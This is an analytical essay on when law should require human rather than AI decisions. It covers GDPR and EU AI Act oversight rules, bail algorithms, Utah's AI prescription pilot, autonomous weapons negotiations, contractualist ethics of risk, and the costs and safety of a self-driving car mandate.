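Huq (2020) observes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that European law has adopted such a right and American law is moving towards it, but that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. He examines the possible justifications for the right and finds each inadequate.

Accuracy cannot justify a right to a human decision where the machine is more accurate, and participation cannot justify it for the many official decisions in which the people affected take no part now, such as a tax office's choice of whom to audit. The demand for reasons is also a difficult justification, because human officials often give none or think of them afterwards. Huq would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning roughly that the system's predicted risks match what happens, with protections for due process, privacy and equality built in.

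Many people prefer to deal with a person. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that this preference may fade and that people may even come to demand decisions by AI. If that happened, a right to a human decision based only on this preference would lose its justification.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute that flaws in human judgement are a reason to replace it. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that arguments for algorithms leave out. This is plausible for a judge deciding which parent a child will live with, but it is hard to see what emotional considerations an official would weigh when calculating a pension.

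In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) takes a position close to Huq's, drawing on several years of experience with the European version of the right. He concludes that the right has failed at everything people hoped it would do, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency. That is a good reason to doubt a general right, but narrower rights could still be justified for decisions where people need something the machine cannot provide.

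### Rule by systems that citizens cannot follow

A citizen might have no complaint about any single decision and still object to living under a system that nobody can understand. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, models this objection on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. Estlund accepted that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denied that knowing better gives them the right to rule. Danaher extends the point to algorithms, arguing that people should be able to understand and take part in the public decisions that coerce them, and that complex algorithms make both harder.

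Critics often complain that agencies and companies keep their algorithms secret. Danaher thinks a problem at least as serious is that people might be unable to understand an algorithm even if they could see all of it. A freedom-of-information law would not fix that. Societies could resist such systems and lose any benefits they bring, or accommodate them, for example by enhancing human minds so that people can understand them. He doubts that either approach would succeed without risking other things people value about public decisions.

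Danaher may be too pessimistic. Most citizens can't follow the tax code, and they influence it mainly by electing people who can change it. Voters who can't follow a bail algorithm's arithmetic could likewise argue about what it should aim at, how many people it may recommend jailing and whether it has worked. This requires legislators to set the aims in public, and a contractor's engineers may settle them first without anyone noticing. Danaher's worry applies much less to software that reads scans, because nearly everyone agrees on what it is for.

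### Explanation, answerability and respect

Suppose a state refuses a woman unemployment benefit because her employer recorded that she resigned. Its explanation should identify the fact that decided her case, accurately enough for her to spot a mistake and judge whether to appeal. If it includes the fact that she would have qualified had she been dismissed, she knows what to dispute.

Software can write a letter explaining an official decision, and if the software applies a simple rule, the explanation will be true. A language model is riskier because it can give fluent reasons that had little to do with its recommendation. Having an official sign the letter doesn't solve this, since the official can't see inside the model either. But officials don't always give their real reasons, so the need for explanation is a stronger argument for using systems whose reasoning outsiders can check than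 for keeping humans in charge.

Answerability requires a person or body that must respond to challenges, can change the result, and faces consequences for getting it wrong. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right requires someone with authority at the appeal, but it doesn't require a human to make every initial decision. If one claimant in twenty appeals, a state could give each appellant far more of an official's time than it could give each claimant if officials decided every case.

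Signing a decision can make a person answerable for it if they have the time, evidence and power to refuse. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how a signer can lack the time. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an AI would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then review. The state wanted to cut the work on each ruling from three hours to five minutes. An hour's hearing produces about 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read, so a referee who hadn't been at the hearing could not check the ruling against the evidence in five minutes.

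The plan also made it easier to agree than to disagree. A referee who accepted the recommendation would just sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The investigation could help find faults in the software, but a busy referee may prefer to avoid it.

Respect is the hardest of these demands to define. At a minimum, it seems to require that someone listen to the person affected and be willing to change the decision in response. A mother about to lose custody of her child has a strong claim to that, and a signature from someone who never met her does not satisfy it. A hearing before a sympathetic judge who must do whatever the AI recommends would be worse than the signature in one way, because it would mislead her into thinking she could influence the decision.

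A human decision can still be disrespectful. Bail hearings that last less than five minutes show defendants little respect, and a defendant might reasonably feel more insulted by a prejudiced judge than by an impartial program. People therefore have the strongest claim to a human decision-maker when the decision is serious, their own account could change it, and the human will listen.

### What European law requires

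Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

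Article 22 makes an exception for decisions authorised by law, so it doesn't prohibit a mandate to use AI. A parliament could require an agency to let an AI decide benefit claims, provided the law protected claimants' rights and interests.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an agency could add a human who approves everything. European data-protection regulators have said that token review doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* objects that the law gives no way to judge the quality of human review. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it added that people are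 entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles a company applied to their data, so a formula alone is not enough.

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates how companies build the system. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

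- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as welfare, policing and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

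Article 14 of the EU AI Act fits poorly with the evidence on overrides, because it requires an override and warns about excessive trust but doesn't require anyone to show that the override improves decisions. The Act's preamble is firmer about courts, stating that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". An EU country that removed judges' power to reject an AI's ruling would therefore be going against the Act, even where the GDPR allowed it.

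### Negligence law and the doctor

Doctors could lose control of diagnosis without any legislature voting for it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predict that ordinary malpractice law could bring this about:

1. A doctor is negligent if her care falls below the standard that the law expects of a competent practitioner.
2. Once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better, using it becomes part of that standard.
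3. A doctor who overrules the machine and turns out to be wrong is then an easy target for a lawsuit, while one who follows it is fairly safe.
4. Hospitals and insurers see little point in paying for a doctor who adds cost and legal risk.

Froomkin and colleagues think demand for a specialty such as radiology "could shrink to near zero" in the long run. They worry mainly about the quality of diagnosis rather than the patient's dignity, and would change the standard of care to require that physicians participate meaningfully.

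An AI's superior performance does not automatically create a legal duty to rely on it. Courts often judge doctors by what other competent doctors do, so the legal standard may not change until common practice does. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a duty to rely on AI should arise only where an institution has endorsed the system and doctors know enough about it to make an informed judgement in the case before them. On that view, a kidney specialist is not negligent merely for ignoring GPT-5, even though it did better than specialists on written cases. No court appears to have held a doctor negligent for failing to consult an AI.

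Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI act without a doctor. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, including treatments for hypertension, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the output for the first 250 patients, and the system has a procedure for passing cases to a human. In its agreement with Doctronic, the state describes the renewals as routine and based on guidelines.

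After five months, the reviewing physicians had agreed with the AI in most cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. That is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because most renewal requests are probably safe to approve. If 95 percent were, a program that approved every request would agree with a careful doctor 95 percent of the time and catch none of the dangerous requests. Even if the physicians had found no serious mistakes in 250 patients, the upper limit on the true rate would be 1.2 percent by the rule of three, or 1,200 serious mistakes in 100,000 renewals.

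Officials have also debated whether the AI system renewing prescriptions in Utah's pilot should have to see a patient's health record from an in-person provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of access with what American clinicians usually know when they renew a prescription, which is the right benchmark. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah felt blindsided by the pilot. The pilot is voluntary and a human originally chose the drug, so it tests whether the doctor may be removed from one narrow step.

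Other states have reserved decisions for clinicians. Since January 2025, California has let health insurers deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity only when a licensed physician or other qualified clinician makes the decision. Arizona adopted a similar rule for denials, effective July 2026. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though therapists may use it for administrative work.

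The insurance rules are better targeted than the Illinois ban. They let software approve care immediately and require a human only when the insurer refuses it, which is when a patient most needs an explanation and someone to argue with. The Illinois ban also stops a patient who can't afford a human therapist from choosing an AI one. That may be wise while the products are unproven, but it will be harder to defend if good trials show they help.

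### Bail and sentencing

A study of judges in a mid-Atlantic city found that bail algorithms can predict better than judges. This result shows whether judges or algorithms would choose better among defendants if the same number went to jail, but not how many people the city should jail.

That number depends on values. Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 20 percent chance of arrest for a new offence if released, and that this estimate is perfectly accurate. Jailing all of them prevents 20 arrests and locks up 80 people who would not have been arrested. A better algorithm can help tell the 20 from the 80, but until it does so perfectly, someone has to decide how much jail time for harmless people is justified to prevent one offence. Arrests also reflect where the police patrol, so predicted arrests are an imperfect measure of future offending.

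People also disagree about what makes a risk score fair. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 400 people in the first group and 200 in the second would be arrested again. A score labels every defendant either high-risk or low-risk. In both groups, 60 percent of those labeled high-risk are arrested again, compared with 10 percent of those labeled low-risk.

| | Group with 400 rearrests | Group with 200 rearrests |
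|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 600 | 200 |
| High risk and arrested again | 360 | 120 |
| High risk but not arrested again | 240 | 80 |
| Everyone not arrested again | 600 | 800 |
| Share of those people wrongly rated high risk | 40% | 10% |

A harmless person in the group with more rearrests is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some such conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have equal rearrest rates or the predictions are perfect. That year the news organisation ProPublica reported a real example from a Florida county, where a commercial score called COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both were largely right about the numbers, so more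 accurate measurement would not have settled the dispute.

Sentencing is harder still because judges are supposed to punish, deter, protect the public and give offenders a chance to reform, and these aims can conflict. A 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old who committed the same robbery, which is a reason to hold him longer. But he is also arguably less to blame because he is immature, which is a reason to release him sooner. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges see COMPAS risk scores but barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

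A legislature could choose the weights and have an AI apply them, which would be more democratic than leaving the choice to whichever judge hears the case. American federal courts tried something similar without AI from 1987, using a grid with 43 levels of offence seriousness and six categories of criminal history. Judges had to sentence within the range the grid gave unless they could justify a departure. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the grid advisory because the mandatory version let judges impose longer sentences based on facts that no jury had found. A sentencing AI that relied on such facts would raise a similar problem under the American constitution, however consistent its sentences were.

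A one-sided rule for bail might capture some of the gain. A state could require judges to release anyone the algorithm recommends releasing, but let them decide whether to jail anyone else. In the mid-Atlantic study, judges jailed 12 percent of the defendants recommended for release, and this rule would have freed them. No one would be jailed on the algorithm's recommendation alone. Victims of people released by mistake would also have a complaint, so the rule should probably exclude charges such as domestic violence, where the victim may know something that the score leaves out.

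Small money disputes are a better place to start than criminal courts, because a court can repay someone who wrongly lost. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes an Estonian plan for an AI to decide claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was developing an AI judge, but the design is sensible because anyone who lost could still get a human decision.

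### Weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is clear that a man is carrying a rifle and not a rake. It also feels no fear or desire to avenge dead friends. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq that Arkin cites, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin expects robots to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though not to be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium until they meet that standard.

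Russia made a cruder version of the argument in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages under the laws of war and that there is no convincing case for new restrictions.

The laws of war already require attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons, to minimise harm to civilians. If Arkin's prediction came true, an army that had a demonstrably safer autonomous weapon and sent soldiers instead could be breaking that rule, much as a doctor who ignored a better diagnostic tool might be negligent.

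But nobody has evidence for these weapons that compares with Waymo's crash record. Armies rarely publish how often they fire, both sides dispute who was a civilian, and an enemy will try to fool the system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, sees particular danger in aiming autonomous weapons at people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It considers tanks, warships and military radars much safer targets because they stay military, unlike a bus, which may carry troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

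Some critics would object even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine with no understanding of life and death should not decide who dies, because this treats its victims as objects. The objection is powerful, but it would also apply to an artillery shell, which doesn't understand death either. And a civilian has little reason to prefer being killed by a soldier who hates her. Defenders of the objection can reply that a person at least chose the shell's target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects people by matching them to a profile. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike.

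The closest precedent is the landmine. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines. If the dignity objection is right, it supports this narrower ban better than a ban on all autonomous weapons. For example, ships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which doesn't violate anyone's dignity. These guns also have to fire faster than a sailor could react.

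Responsibility is a separate problem. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon, because the programmer may have warned that its behaviour was unpredictable, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine is pointless. At the UN talks, one delegation argued that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible for a violation. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed draft wording that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

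States could fill part of this gap in responsibility by assigning it in advance. A commander could answer for using a weapon outside the conditions in which the army had tested it, and the state could owe compensation for every civilian it killed. Criminal guilt is harder to assign, but human control doesn't guarantee prosecution either. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, the military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none of them. If an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians, it would be hard to justify the additional deaths under human control just so that someone could be blamed. That is a reason to improve liability rules, but it applies only once someone has shown that the weapon saves lives.

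Governments have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, their expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the definition covers any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" lethally and without intervention by a human operator. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may even cover sensors and other equipment that could contribute to an attack.

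The elements also call for human judgement and control, but states disagree about what that means. Turkey stated for the record in the United Nations talks that the wording sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control. In the same session, it said the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. The ICRC had called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, although the draft didn't ban targeting people or limit targets to those that are military by nature.

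In November 2026 the member states had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty, as Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. One objection was enough because the convention works by consensus. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Until then, governments that accept the need for human control can largely decide for themselves what it consists of, as Russia had asked in September.

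## Who gains and who loses from a mandate

Early passenger airbags saved lives overall, but they inflated hard enough to kill a small child. Elisa Braver and colleagues reported in 1997 that the airbags lowered front-seat passengers' risk of dying in a frontal crash by 18 percent but raised it by 34 percent for children under ten. Between 1990 and 2008, airbags killed about 290 Americans in low-speed crashes. US regulators, who had made airbags compulsory, responded by allowing weaker ones and off switches for some owners, and later required designs that adjust to whoever is in the seat. An AI mandate could likewise reduce total harm while leaving some people in more danger, poorer, or less able to travel.

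### A lower average with losers

Suppose a million people each have a yearly risk of 10 in 100,000 of dying on the roads, which is close to the real American figure. A self-driving mandate lowers the risk to 2 for 80 percent of them and raises it to 12 for the other 20 percent, perhaps because the cars handle steep, icy roads badly. The average falls to 4, since 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.

| Policy | Risk for the 800,000 | Risk for the 200,000 | Average risk | Deaths a year |
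|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Mandate for everyone | 2 | 12 | 4 | 40 |
| Mandate that exempts the 200,000 | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 36 |

Someone who cares only about total harm would prefer the universal mandate to no mandate, because it prevents a net 60 deaths a year. A rule that nobody's prospects may worsen would forbid it, because deaths in the smaller group rise from 20 to 24. Absolute priority for the worst off would also forbid it, because the highest risk anyone faces rises. A milder priority, which gives extra weight to losses among the worst off, would forbid it only if those losses counted more than 16 times as much as the gains. This is because the larger group is four times the size and each of its members gains 8 units, while each member of the smaller group loses 2.

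The exemption does better than the universal mandate under each of these rules. However, it works only if the danger comes from people's own cars on their own roads. If the 200,000 were pedestrians whom other people's cars failed to notice, exempting them from the mandate would not protect them.

### Prospects and victims

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Each person's objection counts separately, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure a person's objection by their prospects before the policy starts (ex ante) or by the harm they eventually suffer from it (ex post).

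Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the first approach. One of his cases, as Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, presents it, concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives every child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.
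- The third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names everyone knows.

If full health is worth 10 to a child and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99. Every parent thinking only of their own child would choose it, so Frick ranks it best and the third vaccine worst. Someone who judges by outcomes would choose the first vaccine, because the second will almost certainly kill at least one child, and that child's loss is far worse than a paralysed leg.

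The two approaches differ less over the road mandate, because it would prevent some deaths and cause others. If we judge by outcomes, 40 deaths are better than 100, because Scanlon lets numbers decide between equally serious losses. If we judge by prospects, each person in the larger group would lose 8 units of safety without the mandate, while each person in the smaller group would lose 2 with it. The stronger individual objection is therefore to having no mandate, even if everybody knows which group they belong to.

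That comparison omits that the state would be forcing the smaller group into more danger, which is arguably worse than failing to protect the larger one. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) defends a stricter view, also based on people's prospects, that regulators should permit a socially useful risk only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Regulators could meet this condition by setting tougher safety standards or by redirecting some of the benefits to the people who would otherwise lose.

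Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of which is weak. A bystander must let him either kill the hostage in the weak box or mildly but permanently disfigure the other 25. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her, because her death is far worse than any single disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque, however, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed when the villain shoots at the weak box. On a scale where death counts as 0, disfigurement as 9.5 and escaping unharmed as 10, the shooting has an expected value of 9.62 for each hostage, compared with 9.52 for the disfigurements. Frick's approach would therefore sacrifice the person in the weak box simply because nobody can see who it is.

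A company can avoid finding out whom its AI endangers by not testing it. If a car's software is bad at recognising people in wheelchairs but nobody has checked, mandating the car seems to improve every citizen's prospects. Frick accepts skipping a very expensive test to find out which children a vaccine would fail, provided that the limit on spending is justifiable. When the state forces a product on everyone, it should be willing to spend a lot on finding out whom the product endangers. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and proposes discounting people's objections by the objective risk instead of by what anyone happens to know. On that view, it seems, the wheelchair users' objection would be no weaker just because nobody had tested the software.

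Whether to judge a policy by the risks people face or by the harms that result is still disputed. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, argues that judging by outcomes is still defensible, while Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. Counting both seems sensible for a mandate, because the risks are a good guide to whether the law is fair, but what victims are owed is better judged by outcomes.

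### People a human driver would have spared

Even if a mandate lowered everyone's risk from 10 to 4, 40 people in the example would still die each year. Machines and people make different mistakes, so many of those 40 might have survived if people had still been driving. *Autonomous Vehicles Ethics & Law* (2016), from the think tank New America, raised this worry early on.

One could fairly tell a bereaved family that the law had made their daughter safer too, and that before the crash she had as much reason to want it as anyone else. This is a good answer to the complaint that the law wronged her, but it would be false if she belonged to a group whose risk had gone up. The same answer holds for someone who drowns because a jammed seat belt traps him in a sinking car.

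In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen worries instead that automation "would not necessarily save the right lives". In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or swerve into a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not swerve, even though swerving would put one life at risk instead of three, because the students created the danger. In a second case, the three are marathon runners whom misleading signs have sent onto an open road. They couldn't have known the road was open, so they have the same claim to protection as the bystander, and the driver should swerve towards him to spare them.

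Telling these cases apart requires quickly judging what people knew and intended. Kauppinen thinks humans do this fairly well and software does not. He accepts that a large enough safety gain might outweigh this weakness, but suggests that people could take over driving where collisions with pedestrians are likely.

Waymo's record suggests that this would be a mistake. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. Even if all 7 injured someone blameless, blameless pedestrians would still be safer around Waymo's cars as long as more than 7 of the 93 human crashes would have injured someone blameless. That seems very likely.

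Kauppinen's other conclusion has held up better. Suppose a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and can either hit a sunbather in a park or drive into a ravine, which would probably kill its passenger. The passenger chose an activity she knew might endanger others, and the sunbather didn't, so by default the car should put more of the risk on the passenger. She bears only a little responsibility, so Kauppinen suggests the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4 in 5 chance of risking her life and a 1 in 5 chance of risking the sunbather's.

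A mandate would weaken this argument somewhat. In Kauppinen's account, people are responsible for a danger only if they acted voluntarily and could have avoided it without unreasonable hardship. Someone going out for lunch would still meet those conditions, but a nurse who can reach her hospital only in a car the law requires her to use may not, in which case it would be fairer for her and bystanders to share the risk more equally. Because passengers could no longer reject a car whose priorities they disliked, legislators should set those priorities openly instead of leaving them to manufacturers.

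### Gains by road user

So far, the main groups of road users all seem to benefit from Waymo's cars. The table uses the company's figures to June 2026. The ranges below allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact.

| Person injured | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
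| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The human figures include Waymo's correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reductions would be about 89, 80 and 73 percent. These are large gains for people who never chose to ride in the cars, and they strengthen the case based on harm to others.

The gains are uneven. Injury crashes fell by 90 percent in San Francisco but by 65 percent in Los Angeles. People inside a Waymo also seem to gain more than people in the vehicles it collides with. Crashes that set off the Waymo's own airbag fell by 95 percent, but those that set off only another vehicle's airbag fell by about 56 percent. Many of the latter probably involve a human driver running into the Waymo.

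The table can't show whether smaller groups lose. If wheelchair users accounted for 1 percent of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes and Waymo's cars doubled that group's risk, they would be in about two crashes instead of one, and the overall reduction could still be 93 percent.

The British government faces this problem in its draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles. Its consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users. The draft principle is weaker, since it rules out only "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". An increase from 10 to 12 would clearly violate the stated aim, but a company could argue that it was proportionate given everyone else's gains. That wording may be tolerable in a law that permits self-driving cars, but a law that compels people to use them should adopt the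 stricter aim.

### Systems that work worse for some people

Tests of pedestrian-detection software show why small groups need separate checks. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Xinyue Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight programs on street images labelled with people's age, sex and skin tone. The programs missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points, and were worse at detecting women at night. These were research programs that relied on ordinary cameras. Waymo's cars also use radar and lasers, which measure distance and work in the dark, so their gaps may be much smaller. Outsiders can't check this because Waymo doesn't publish pedestrian injuries by age.

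The evidence from medicine is more worrying because it includes a comparison with human experts. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2025) tested AI models that read chest X-rays about as well as specialists overall. The models missed disease in women and Black patients more often than radiologists did, and the gap was widest for Black women. A hospital that required doctors to follow such a model could keep its average accuracy while shifting missed diagnoses onto patients who already tend to get worse care.

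Language models can also treat patients unequally. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich than for otherwise identical patients described as poor. The study doesn't show that doctors would have been fairer, and some might be worse. A mandate should depend on how the AI compares with the clinicians it would replace, separately for each group of patients.

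### Price and access

Bhargava and Berkey's moral argument applies only where the safer car costs about the same, which is not yet true for most Americans. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that the average ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 with Waymo, $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) puts Waymo's average trip in California at 3.9 miles. If the San Francisco rides were about that long, Waymo cost roughly $5 a mile. The motoring organisation AAA estimated in 2025 that owning and running a new car cost about 77 cents a mile.

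At $5 a mile, someone who travels 12,000 miles a year would pay $60,000, almost three-quarters of the median American household's income. Longer trips cost less per mile, and prices will probably fall as fleets grow. But poorer people often drive old cars they have already paid for, so they would lose more from a ban than the comparison with a new car suggests. Banning only new ordinary cars would spare them at first, but their next car would cost more as the supply of used cars shrank.

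A mandate also depends on the service being available where people live. Hatlestad, a climate campaigner who opposes robotaxi expansion in San Diego, complains that Waymo's public filings conceal where trips begin and end, so outsiders can't tell whether the company neglects whole neighbourhoods. The same article reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, after three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone. The ban may hardly affect a rider in central San Francisco, but it leaves someone with a 40-mile commute without much of a substitute for driving.

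Rural households would be the hardest to serve. About a fifth of Americans live in rural areas, where roughly two-fifths of road deaths occur, so rural residents could gain more than most from safer cars. Yet a taxi company earns little from customers who live miles apart, and there is hardly any evidence of how safe driverless cars are on rural roads. In the two-group example, rural households could easily belong to the 20 percent.

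Disabled people could be among those who gain or lose the most from a mandate. In a 2017 survey, 25.5 million Americans said that a disability made it hard for them to travel outside the home. Blind passengers can already ride alone in Waymo's driverless cars, but in 2025 the company still sent a human-driven van to passengers who needed a wheelchair ramp. If a city banned human driving before driverless cars had ramps, it would take away the only vehicles that some of these passengers could use.

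### Drivers' jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, with median pay of $57,440. Many more people drive buses, taxis and delivery vans. Much of the political resistance to robotaxis in 2026 has come from these workers and their representatives. Hatlestad reports that United Taxi Workers of San Diego warned about lost livelihoods, and that the regional transit agency's board voted to oppose Waymo's expansion without local oversight.

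In New York, state senator Luis Sepulveda wants a law requiring a human driver in every vehicle for hire. In a July 2026 interview for Reason, a libertarian magazine, he told the columnist John Stossel that robotaxis would put more than 100,000 people out of work "almost overnight". The number is plausible, since New York City licenses more than that many taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but the speed is implausible because a company would need years to build a fleet of that size. Sepulveda also said of Waymo, "let them pay for the disruption to the labor force".

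Stossel replied that politicians who delay self-driving cars have blood on their hands. As a rough estimate, if 100,000 drivers each drove 30,000 miles a year at the national death rate, and AI could prevent four-fifths of the deaths, keeping those drivers would lead to about 29 more deaths a year. That is a lot of deaths to accept for the sake of jobs that the state could compensate people for losing, though it is a tiny share of the country's road deaths.

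Stossel also pointed out that most typists and lift operators found other work. But low unemployment doesn't show that the people who lost their jobs recovered. A 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25 percent less years later.

Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that long-serving men who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania had death rates 10 to 15 percent higher even twenty years later. A 50-year-old American man has about a 5 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, so an increase of that size means at least 50 extra deaths per 100,000 men a year. Road accidents kill about 20 per 100,000. If displaced truck drivers suffered as badly as the Pennsylvania men, a mandate could put them in more danger overall, even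 if it eliminated road deaths. They might do better, because many of the Pennsylvania men lost their jobs when local industry was collapsing.

### The suppliers' gains

A mandate would force people to buy from the few companies able to meet it. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. If a lack of competition let those companies charge an extra 10 cents a mile, people would pay them $330 billion more each year. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would pay an extra $1,200.

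Compulsory car insurance is a partial precedent, since it also requires people to buy from private companies. Many American states review insurers' prices, and states arrange coverage for drivers whom ordinary insurers turn away. California offers a cheap policy to good drivers on low incomes. Legislators could impose similar duties on robotaxi companies and wait until several competing suppliers had qualified before imposing a mandate. Competition would also make a city less dependent on any one supplier during a failure.

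### What a fair mandate would have to repair

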